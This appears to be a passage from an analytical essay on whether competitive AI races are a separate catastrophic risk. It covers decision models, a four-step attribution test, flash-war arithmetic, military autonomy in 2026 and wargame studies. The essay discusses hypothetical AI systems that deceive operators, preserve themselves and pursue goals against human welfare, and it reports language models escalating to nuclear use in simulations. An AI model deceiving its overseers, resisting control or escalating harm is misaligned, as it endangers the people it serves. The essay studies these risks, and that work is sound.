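Hendrycks and colleagues describe a choice between a 10 percent chance of human extinction and a 99 percent chance of losing a war. This choice can be worked out in the same way. The answer depends on those two figures, on how likely the country is to win if it accepts the extinction risk, and on how bad defeat would be.

Suppose victory is worth 1, extinction 0 and defeat d. If gambling carries a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise an even chance of winning, it is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5d), or 0.45 + 0.45d. Holding back, with a 1% chance of winning and a 99% chance of defeat, is worth 0.01 + 0.99d. Gambling is therefore the better choice unless d is more than 0.44/0.54, or about 0.81. A leader would hold back only if defeat were worth more than about four-fifths as much as victory, as it might be in a minor border dispute.

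A leader who cares about neutral countries and future generations might give extinction a negative value. The lower that value, the harder the gamble is to justify.

| Value of extinction | The gamble pays if defeat is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.63 |
| −2 | 0.44 |
| −4.4 | 0 |
| −10 | −1.04 |

The gamble is worth taking only if extinction is less than 5.4 times as bad as defeat, with both measured as losses relative to victory. For example, a leader who values defeat at 0.5 would gamble if extinction were worth −1 but not if it were worth −2. The simpler estimate of the threshold, about ten times, assumes that a country that survives the gamble is certain to win.

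The example leaves out the risk the enemy takes. If the enemy runs a separate 10 percent risk, the chance of extinction when both go ahead is 19 percent. The thresholds in the table stay the same, because the enemy's risk affects both of the leader's options in the same proportion. Each leader can therefore calculate correctly that a 10 percent risk is worth accepting, even though the combined risk is almost twice as large.

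### Where the disaster comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two sources for the 10 percent. Militaries could lose control of superhuman AI weapons, or automated bioweapons research could leak a deadly pathogen. The overview already covers these dangers under rogue AI and organizational risks.

Most of the formal models don't specify what would cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the probability of an AI disaster rises as the winner takes fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster occurs at a given rate once capability passes the safe limit.

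Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more explicit and interprets the danger as misalignment. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set to give the companies the best joint result, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

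By these figures, the race makes a catastrophe from misalignment about 18 times as likely. A column for competition would hold numbers like this one, but this one depends heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delay helps in the model because a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would increase the risk, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer.

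These models therefore support calling competition an amplifier of other risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats competitive pressure as often working through other mechanisms, such as weaker evaluation or earlier deployment, rather than causing a catastrophe on its own. It adds that anyone assessing a particular case still has to show that competition has these effects.

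The models cannot show whether competition can also cause a catastrophe directly, as well as by raising other risks, because the same equations describe both cases. Polborn introduces the catastrophe with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, then suggests that it could equally represent AI rapidly replacing most jobs. The first would be an accident, while the second could result from competition without one.

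## Testing whether a race is a separate cause

A thought experiment can separate a race that amplifies other dangers from one that causes catastrophe by itself, which the formal models can't do. It involves imagining the race without any of the dangers the other categories cover, then considering what could still go wrong.

Suppose that:

- (a) nobody intends mass harm,
- (b) every AI system does what its operator wants, and
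- (c) nothing malfunctions.

If no catastrophe can happen in that world, the race could cause one only in combination with misuse, misalignment or an accident, and any resulting catastrophe belongs under one of those headings. If a catastrophe can still happen, the fourth step is (d) to check whether it would have happened without competition. Only a catastrophe that passes the first three steps and would not have happened without competition counts as residual race risk.

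Step (d) matters because some harms can occur without malicious actors or rivals. A government with no enemies and a single supplier of AI might still hand its decisions to machines out of laziness. A race can also account for only part of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe under (a) to (c) were 5 percent with a race and 2 percent without one, the race would account for 3 percentage points.

### The overview's two stories

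The 2023 overview illustrates the military race with a story called "Automated Warfare". AI systems make better plans than officers, so the officers come to rely on them. Then a new technology makes surprise attacks faster, and military leaders reluctantly let machines retaliate without human approval. The leaders know a fault could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's machines respond, and the resulting war ends before anyone works out how it began.

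The false detection violates supposition (c), and without it neither side's machines would have anything to retaliate against. The race still matters a great deal. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on. In the story, competition has removed the person in Petrov's position, so a similar fault leads to war. The war therefore belongs under accidents, with the race as an amplifier.

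Someone might object that supposition (c) rules out too much. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems. If a sensor is bound to fail eventually, it seems odd to blame the sensor and not the people who connected it to the missiles. That is a good reason for working on automation before sensor reliability, but not for listing the same war twice.

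The corporate story, "Autonomous Economy", begins with people letting AI draft their emails. Companies then automate whole departments because their rivals do. Business becomes too fast for people to follow, so they give up more control, and eventually they lose the ability to govern themselves. Some people think AI systems deserve rights, which makes it harder to turn the systems off. In the end the systems pursue their own goals without regard for human welfare.

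This story contradicts supposition (b) early on, when people unknowingly copy deceptive and self-preserving systems because those systems perform well. A system that deceives its operator is misaligned whether a careless programmer or market competition made it that way.

If the systems had stayed honest and obedient, the ending would not have happened, but people would still have lost their skills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this possibility separately, under enfeeblement. Nobody attacks anyone and nothing breaks, but people no longer have effective control. They count this as an existential risk, so the scenario passes the first three steps.

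Step (d) is harder. The overview attributes this dependence partly to competition, but also says that people may give up functions "out of convenience", which doesn't require rivals. A monopoly could sell an equally helpful assistant, and its customers would forget how to manage without it.

Competition may matter more when people try to stop depending on AI. A country with obedient AI could order it to hand work back and teach people the skills they had lost. If the country had no rivals, it would lose some comfort and output by doing this. With rivals, it might lose its markets or a war, so it would wait for others to go first. In that case, people would become dependent because AI is convenient and stay dependent because of competition. Only the part of the risk that depends on competition would be residual race risk.

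### The comparison missing from the race chapter

Hendrycks and colleagues defend organizational risk as a separate category by citing disasters that happened with little competition. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded. Three months later, an inadequately prepared night shift at Chernobyl, a state-run plant, mishandled a safety test. If organizations can fail this badly without much rivalry, a race is not the only cause of their failures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) also supports the category, arguing from three past technological disasters that AI developers can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure without negligence or malice.

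A matching argument for the race would need an example of a disaster that competition caused without malice, misalignment or malfunction. The overview's chapter on the race has no such argument. Two of its industrial examples, the Pinto and the Boeing crashes, involve defective products. A third is the 1984 leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training. Competition may have encouraged the cuts, but the deaths came from an accident.

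Two other examples in the chapter come closer, although Hendrycks and colleagues use them for other purposes. The first is social media, where platforms that refuse to use addictive formats lose users to platforms that use them. The recommendation software works, it does what the company wants, and the company doesn't want to hurt anyone. But a monopoly would also want people's attention, so step (d) is uncertain, and the harm falls far short of a catastrophe. The second is climate change, where the harm is large enough but depends less on rivalry, since people would burn fuel to keep warm even if nobody competed with them. A convincing precedent would need harm on the scale of climate change and a closer link to competition than either example has.

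### One system's aims or a whole economy's

Because there is no precedent to examine, the argument relies on imagined cases, and the best known is the production web. It comes from Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies. They structured the taxonomy like an engineer's fault tree, with a series of yes-or-no questions that classifies every possible harm. The first question is whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The other five types have identifiable creators and cover effects that are bigger than expected, effects that are worse than expected, willful indifference, weaponization by criminals, and weaponization by states.

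A fault tree assigns every harm to a category, but some categories may be empty. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the earlier taxonomy sorts harms by intent and does not explicitly consider the death of everyone. The case for a Type 1 catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the story.

Critch and Russell's story begins well. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, prices fall, and most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals close faster, and eventually they supply all of one another's needs. They then have no commercial reason to protect anybody, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell attribute the handover of control to competitive pressure, and add that people could not agree on when to slow down.

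Critch had already published several versions in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Managers lose their jobs first in one version, engineers do in another, and banks also automate in a third, but all the versions end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. He invented all the endings, so their agreement isn't evidence, but it makes his claim clear. The best case for treating the race as a separate cause is his claim that correcting one company or one AI system would achieve little, because competition would bring another to take its place.

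The best argument against it is that the production web violates supposition (b). Critch and Russell write that the companies pursued objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence", and that people could not stop them. An AI manager whose goals matched its board's would have warned the board about the loss of oxygen, because it would kill the directors too. Other boards, and governments, would have received the same warning from their own systems. Governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and a few powerful governments could force the rest to slow down.

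A company could also look after people without falling far behind. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits while another spends 5 percent of its profits on human needs and reinvests the rest, and both earn the same rate of return on their capital. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold. On this view, competition explains why people use AI before they have aligned it properly, but properly aligned AI would prevent the disaster, so the race is not a separate risk.

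Critch's side can answer that the main drawback of checking with people is delay. If a board has to approve every important decision, the company has to wait for the board to meet. The board therefore tells the AI to stop asking, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then suit the directors less well. Every board would prefer that all boards keep checking, but none will do so alone. Each AI follows its instructions, but the result is one no operator wanted.

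Whether these systems are misaligned depends on whether "what its operator wants" means the operator's instructions or the operator's interests. If it means interests, a system that keeps its owner satisfied while drifting away from what the owner needs is clearly misaligned. If "misalignment" also covers a whole economy that drifts away from human interests, then by definition no race risk remains once misalignment is counted, but the boards' predicament does remain if the term covers only a single system that departs from its instructions.

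Part of the disagreement is over whether boards and governments would act on accurate warnings in time. That is a factual question, so a definition can't settle it. Governments have avoided nuclear war since 1945 but have responded slowly to climate change for decades, so there is some historical evidence for both sides.

### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that competition deserves attention whether or not it leaves a separate risk. He defines structural risk as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI develops and spreads within society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. He divides it into three kinds:

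- structural causes, such as a race that leads a company to release a misaligned model before testing it
- AI systems that cause further harm, such as one that somebody uses to design a bioweapon
- feedback loops

One of Kilian's feedback loops is the race itself. Companies hurry to stay ahead of one another, and governments invest more because they worry about national security, which makes the companies hurry more. He thinks China's merging of civilian and military research increased American distrust in this way. American restrictions on advanced chips then led to a black market and sped up China's own chipmaking.

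None of these examples establishes a residual race risk. The untested model fails at step (b) and the bioweapon fails at step (a). The feedback loop speeds up a race but is not itself a catastrophe. This is not a serious problem for Kilian's view, since he calls structural risks distinct from accidents and misuse but also "foundational to their character and severity". He concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a category.

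Clarke and Whittlestone explain that perspective with an avalanche analogy in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Someone who wants to prevent avalanches can try to stop each hiker who might set one off, or can look at the steepness of the trails. Steepness helps explain many avalanches, including those that careless hikers start. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that if structure is a perspective of this kind, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural.

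In a 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural. He counts even stories about rogue AI as structural, because the developers in them race and cut corners. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise revised their scores because severe harms can be "traced back" to competition. Tracing harms back is a reasonable way to find what competition influences, but it can't show which harms competition causes by itself.

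Suppose ten catastrophes are possible in a world with an AI race. Terrorists cause three of them with models that companies released too early. Rogue AI that nobody tested properly causes four, and accidents at hurried companies cause two. In the tenth, every company feared falling behind, so obedient machines now run an economy that no longer supports people.

| Rule for counting a catastrophe under the race | Number counted |
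|---|---|
| Competition contributed to it | 10 |
| It passes the four-step test, and misalignment means one system departing from its instructions | 1 |
| It passes the four-step test, and misalignment includes an economy drifting from human interests | 0 |

The result can also depend on how "accident" is defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines misalignment narrowly, as an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent, so the obedient economy doesn't qualify. But the same work describes accidents as cases where people or AI systems make decisions that lead to harm without realizing the consequences. If the boards failed to foresee the outcome, the tenth catastrophe counts as an accident, and no catastrophe remains to be attributed to the race.

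Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter test, which counts a harm as structural only if changing a single person or system would not have prevented it. Even under this test, "structural" is too broad. Suppose a hundred companies release AI systems with the same dangerous flaw, and any twenty of the systems could together cause a disaster. The disaster is structural because correcting one system would not prevent it, but it adds nothing to the residual race risk because correcting all of them would.

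Someone compiling a list of risks should therefore define misalignment and accident before examining any cases. Narrower definitions are more useful because they separate problems with different solutions. A company's engineers may be able to fix a system that ignores its instructions, but they can't persuade the boards of rival companies to keep checking their own systems.

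## Tracing the military route: from faster weapons to a flash war

The war in the overview's "Automated Warfare" story starts with a malfunction, so it counts as an accident that competition made worse. But a war could also result from automated forces that all work as designed, and that war would be harder to classify under a risk category other than the AI race. Both kinds of war have mostly the same mechanism.

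### How checking becomes a handicap

An autonomous weapon can react sooner than a remotely piloted one because it doesn't wait for a pilot. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) therefore expect countries with autonomous systems to fight faster than countries without them. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which fighting moves too fast for humans to make the decisions.

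Human review then becomes a handicap. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to check a warning of attack. If the enemy's missiles take ten minutes to arrive, the officer can finish in time. If faster weapons cut the warning to three minutes, the government must either absorb the first strike or respond before the check is finished. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI center at Ukraine's defense ministry, described the same problem to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in each combat decision, but Tsvok said that AI could eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down.

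Each side then delegates more because it expects the other to. Eventually both sides have machines that can respond to an attack without human approval, and one side's response is an attack that the other side's machines will detect.

Competition matters more at some of these steps than at others. At the first, AI would make an army faster even if its enemy had none. At the second, human review becomes a handicap only when the enemy is fast, but that speed may come from ordinary missiles. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. Competition matters most at the third step, since the leaders in the overview's story would prefer every country to automate less. The fourth needs no further competition, because once the machines have their instructions and weapons, their responses would set one another off even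 if both governments stopped racing.

The pressure to delegate also varies between countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can take an hour to check whether a warning is real. But AI might weaken that confidence. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) points out that AI could make previously secure launch sites easier to find and destroy. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first few minutes has a much stronger reason to automate.

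### Ten false alarms a year

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much losing human review could matter. Two hostile countries together get ten false alarms a year, or 200 in 20 years. Each alarm leads to a mistaken strike unless a check stops it. If a check stops each alarm with probability p, the chance that it stops all 200 is p²⁰⁰, and the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − p²⁰⁰.

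| Check on each alarm | Share of false alarms stopped | Mistaken strikes expected in 20 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review in both countries | 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Human review in one, a faster automatic check in the other | 99.9% and 99% | 1.1 | 67% |
| Automatic check in both | 99% | 2 | 87% |
| Automatic check, then human review, in both | 99.999% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

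The second row, which assumes that each country gets half the alarms, shows why restraint by one country is unattractive. If its rival has automated, going back to human review lowers the risk only from 87 to 67 percent and leaves the country slower than its rival.

The last row shows that automation doesn't have to be dangerous. A program that screens alarms before an officer sees them makes both countries much safer, if the two checks fail independently. The risk rises when the program replaces the officer because there is no time for both. Horowitz and colleagues also think autonomous systems could sometimes give a country more time and make nuclear escalation less likely.

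All these figures assume that the alarms are independent, so that failing to stop one doesn't change the chance of stopping the next. Real failures may well cluster. Suppose both countries buy the same program, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets every false alarm through and otherwise works perfectly. On average it still stops 99 percent of false alarms, but the chance of a mistaken strike in 20 years is 1 percent instead of 87 percent. Clustering can also raise the risk, because people are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis. If one of the ten alarms each year comes during a crisis, and reviewers stop only 95 percent of those, the chance of a mistaken strike under human review rises from 18 to 70 percent.

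A mistaken strike may not lead to war, because the country it hits may work out what happened or decide not to retaliate. If both countries use the automatic check but leave retaliation to people, and those people decide against it nine times out of ten, the chance that an alarm leads to war falls back to one in a thousand, and the chance of war over 20 years is 18 percent. So a country that needs machines to spot an attack can still make war much less likely by keeping people in charge of retaliation.

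### A fault, and the officer who doubted it

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a missile warning based only on a feeling and one piece of reasoning. The system had reported five missiles, and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five when it had so many more.

Petrov's check worked because he knew something about wars that the sensors did not measure. An engineer could have added a rule to ignore very small attacks, but only if they had thought of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it.

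It is hard to know whether the Soviets would have launched a counterstrike if Petrov had passed the warning on, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they probably would have. His superiors would still have had to decide, and an attack of only five missiles might have looked as odd to them as it did to him. An automatic system with authority to launch would have removed both his judgment and theirs from the decision.

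### When every program works as designed

Financial markets provide a precedent that involved no faulty sensor. In a joint report on the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the worst of the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell even faster.

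In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the records of individual trades and found that the high-speed traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Their programs' usual behavior did harm in those conditions.

The fund's sale may not have been the only cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he never meant to fill, and said that these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this kind of manipulation, though his effect on prices that day is still disputed. The crash might therefore count partly as misuse. But his orders, or the fund's, would not have caused a collapse without the ordinary programs.

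A smaller case from 2011 shows the feedback more clearly. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. He worked out that the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, presumably to be the cheapest, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and needed a margin because it planned to buy one from the first if someone ordered it.

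Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). From a starting price of $100, about 52 rounds would take it to the peak Eisen recorded, $23,698,655.93. The programs updated about once a day, so the climb took weeks. At a hundred rounds a second, it would have taken about half a second. The climb ended when one seller apparently noticed and cut the price to about $106.

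The same arithmetic applies to automated retaliation. Suppose each country orders its systems to answer any strike with 20 percent more force, hoping to deter further strikes. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, so after ten exchanges the fighting is 38 times as heavy. If one country instead answers with 20 percent less force, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.96 and the fighting dies down. One side's restraint could therefore be enough to stop the escalation, but a government in a tense rivalry may fear that a weak reply will invite another attack.

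The trigger for such an exchange could be a real event. A patrol drone might follow its own country's map across a disputed border, and the other country's guns might correctly identify it and fire. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* gives a similar example, in which automated border systems accidentally start firing on one another. If a sensor error started the firing, the case would be like Petrov's, but with no person on duty. The firing could also start without any component failing, if each system identified the other correctly and followed its orders.

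Neither government could find this problem by testing its own systems, because the danger comes from how the two sides' systems interact. An Amazon seller could have looked up the rival's price, but each government keeps its systems' rules secret so that the other can't exploit them.

### What stops a crash

In 2010 software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures were trading, detected that further orders would move the price too far and halted the contract for five seconds. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers came back, and prices soon began to recover. Shares elsewhere kept trading erratically for some minutes, with a few selling for a penny, and the exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades. Regulators have since extended the use of automatic halts. A 7 percent fall in the main American share index now stops trading across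 the market for 15 minutes.

A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone, so a trader who is forced to wait loses nothing to a rival. No equivalent body can pause both sides in a war. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot do so within five seconds, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. A country can program its own forces to stop after a certain number of strikes and wait for orders, but it then has to worry that the enemy's forces will not stop, which is why it automated its forces.

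Markets also have people who profit by ending the spiral. When a sound company's shares cost a penny, someone will buy them, and the buying pushes the price back up. Nobody makes a similar profit by stepping between two armies. Strikes also can't be cancelled afterwards, as the most absurd trades can.

War does have physical delays. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and aircraft and ships take longer. Armies also run out of ammunition. These limits leave people some time to use a hotline, if they haven't delegated the decision to launch. The limits are much weaker in cyberattacks and in short-range fighting between drones, so an exchange too fast for people is most plausible there. Such an exchange might kill few people by itself. The greater danger is that it spreads. For example, a cyberattack might disrupt the computers that control a country's nuclear weapons,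 and the government might take this as a sign that a first strike is coming. Horowitz and colleagues describe a related danger in conventional war, where a country that fears a very quick defeat may turn to nuclear weapons sooner.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Ukraine and Russia have moved furthest in public view. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent. That figure is only a loose measure of autonomy, because human pilots still flew most of the drones in June 2026. Both armies also have drones that use AI to navigate, recognize targets and guide themselves to them (McAuliffe, 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands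 of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years but has not arrived.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that an autonomous weapon is one that makes its own decisions about whom to kill. It is hard to say when one first did so:

- Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the first use was probably in Libya in 2020.
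- In June 2026 the Ukrainian journalist Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, relayed a drone developer's account of a trial about two years earlier, in which drones that chose their own targets may have killed people.
- A Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, relays a New York Times report that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

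The evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case comes from one side of the war. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that AI had chosen the final target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone seems to have been heading for a gas station when it hit a wall, and debris killed the three civilians. The AI may therefore have chosen a target, but it probably did not target the civilians.

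In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of November 30 calls for an initial capability by October 1, 2027. The United States and Russia also oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

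People may also have the final say over a strike but little real control over it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an Israeli program, Lavender, that scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A person who approves a strike based on such a score may have no time to question it. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

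All this is good evidence that militaries are automating and that rivalry speeds this up, but it is weaker evidence for the flash war mechanism, which depends on speed. Armies have reasons besides speed to want autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs no link keeps going. Ukraine is trying ground robots because it is short of soldiers. The Pentagon memo describes the new command's mission largely as producing cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. A jammed drone that picks which truck to hit endangers anyone nearby, but it doesn't start a chain of retaliation.

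The last step also needs automatic responses, and there is much less public evidence of those. Tsvok wants a single system that recommends decisions from the front line up to strategic command. For now it would advise human commanders, but he expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years if the fighting continues. A 2014 leak revealed the nearest case to automatic retaliation, a program called MonsterMind that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, was developing to detect and block cyberattacks by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a suggestion that it might one day strike back as well.

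### Applying the test of separate causes

A flash war that begins with a false alarm fails the test at step (c), so it belongs under accidents. In the worked example, if both countries would otherwise have kept human review, the race accounts for the rise from 18 to 87 percent and is therefore a very powerful amplifier. All 69 percentage points belong in the column for competition beside accidents, and none count as residual race risk.

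The war between two systems that each strike back a little harder can pass the test. Both governments want to deter an attack and neither wants mass harm, the machines follow their orders, and every sensor reads correctly. Step (d) depends on whether the war would have happened without the race to automate. Human commanders have escalated many wars, and they can also follow an order to strike back harder, but they usually have hours or days between exchanges in which to change their minds. A war counts as a result of the race only if this delay would have prevented it and a country gave up the delay because it feared a rival's automation.

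A broad definition of misalignment or accident would still cover such a war, since neither government wanted or foresaw it, but the remedies would be different. These two countries needed to know how their orders would interact, or to agree on a pause. Better sensors prevent false alarms, and better training makes a system follow its orders, but neither would have helped them.

The military route therefore leaves some residual race risk, but the best-known examples, Petrov's alarm and the overview's story, don't help estimate its size because both start with a fault. Real border incidents are probably much more common than false warnings of nuclear attack, so a war would have more chances to start without a fault. Most border incidents involve small forces, however, and would become a catastrophe only if the automatic replies escalated to much larger weapons.

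## Checking the evidence on automated escalation

Nobody has fought a flash war yet, so researchers study automated escalation with wargames, in which players run governments or armies in an invented crisis. In most of the recent games, the players are AI systems. Some of these games have produced alarming figures, but the figures change a lot with the rules and instructions.

### People commanding machines

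*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame of conventional conflict that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran for RAND with human players, AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. This is closer to the flash war mechanism than any of the later games, where AI players take turns or answer a single question and nobody runs out of time to intervene. But a single exploratory game can't show how often this would happen, or whether the same players would have avoided escalation with slower weapons.

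The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. A government might therefore delegate decisions to machines to show resolve, even when speed gives it no advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments with people suggested that a threat backed by an automated system may be more believable because people have less control over it.

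### Language models as national leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into a cautious assistant. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight copies of a model each led a country for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to war. The game began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human control group. Its result is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced all five models several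 times over.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. He ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, with no human players. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model announced what it would do and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from its announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

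In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. In 16 games, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. This rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the player intended, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident.

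The figure of 20 games may overstate how many had an actual nuclear strike. It includes every choice from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the higher steps are only threats. Payne mentions that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted in full only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so an early strike made later threats more valuable. The models received the results after each turn, though not the numbers behind the actions, so they could learn what worked. These rules make it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

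However, the rules did not force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate to nuclear use. It reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting a game against itself as two appearances. But the crises with deadlines also had more desperate stories. One briefing warned of an imminent enemy attack and added, "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline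 from that of the story.

### The same model under different rules

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected AI players to escalate but at first found the opposite. Their game put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

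League and Dawson suggest that the game's objective, rather than the model's character, causes escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could invent moves, while Payne's chose from a list. Either difference could explain why their first two versions escalated less than his games.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Language models learn from published writing, and published writing about nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Because deterrence depends on appearing willing to use nuclear weapons, governments also exaggerate their willingness in public and keep their doubts private. This may explain why a model with an aggressive goal turns to nuclear threats. It can't be the whole explanation, or Red and Blue would probably have fought in the first two versions as well.

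Small changes in instructions can matter as much as the goal. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win. The prompt included nothing about civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each of three situations 30 times per model in each of four languages.

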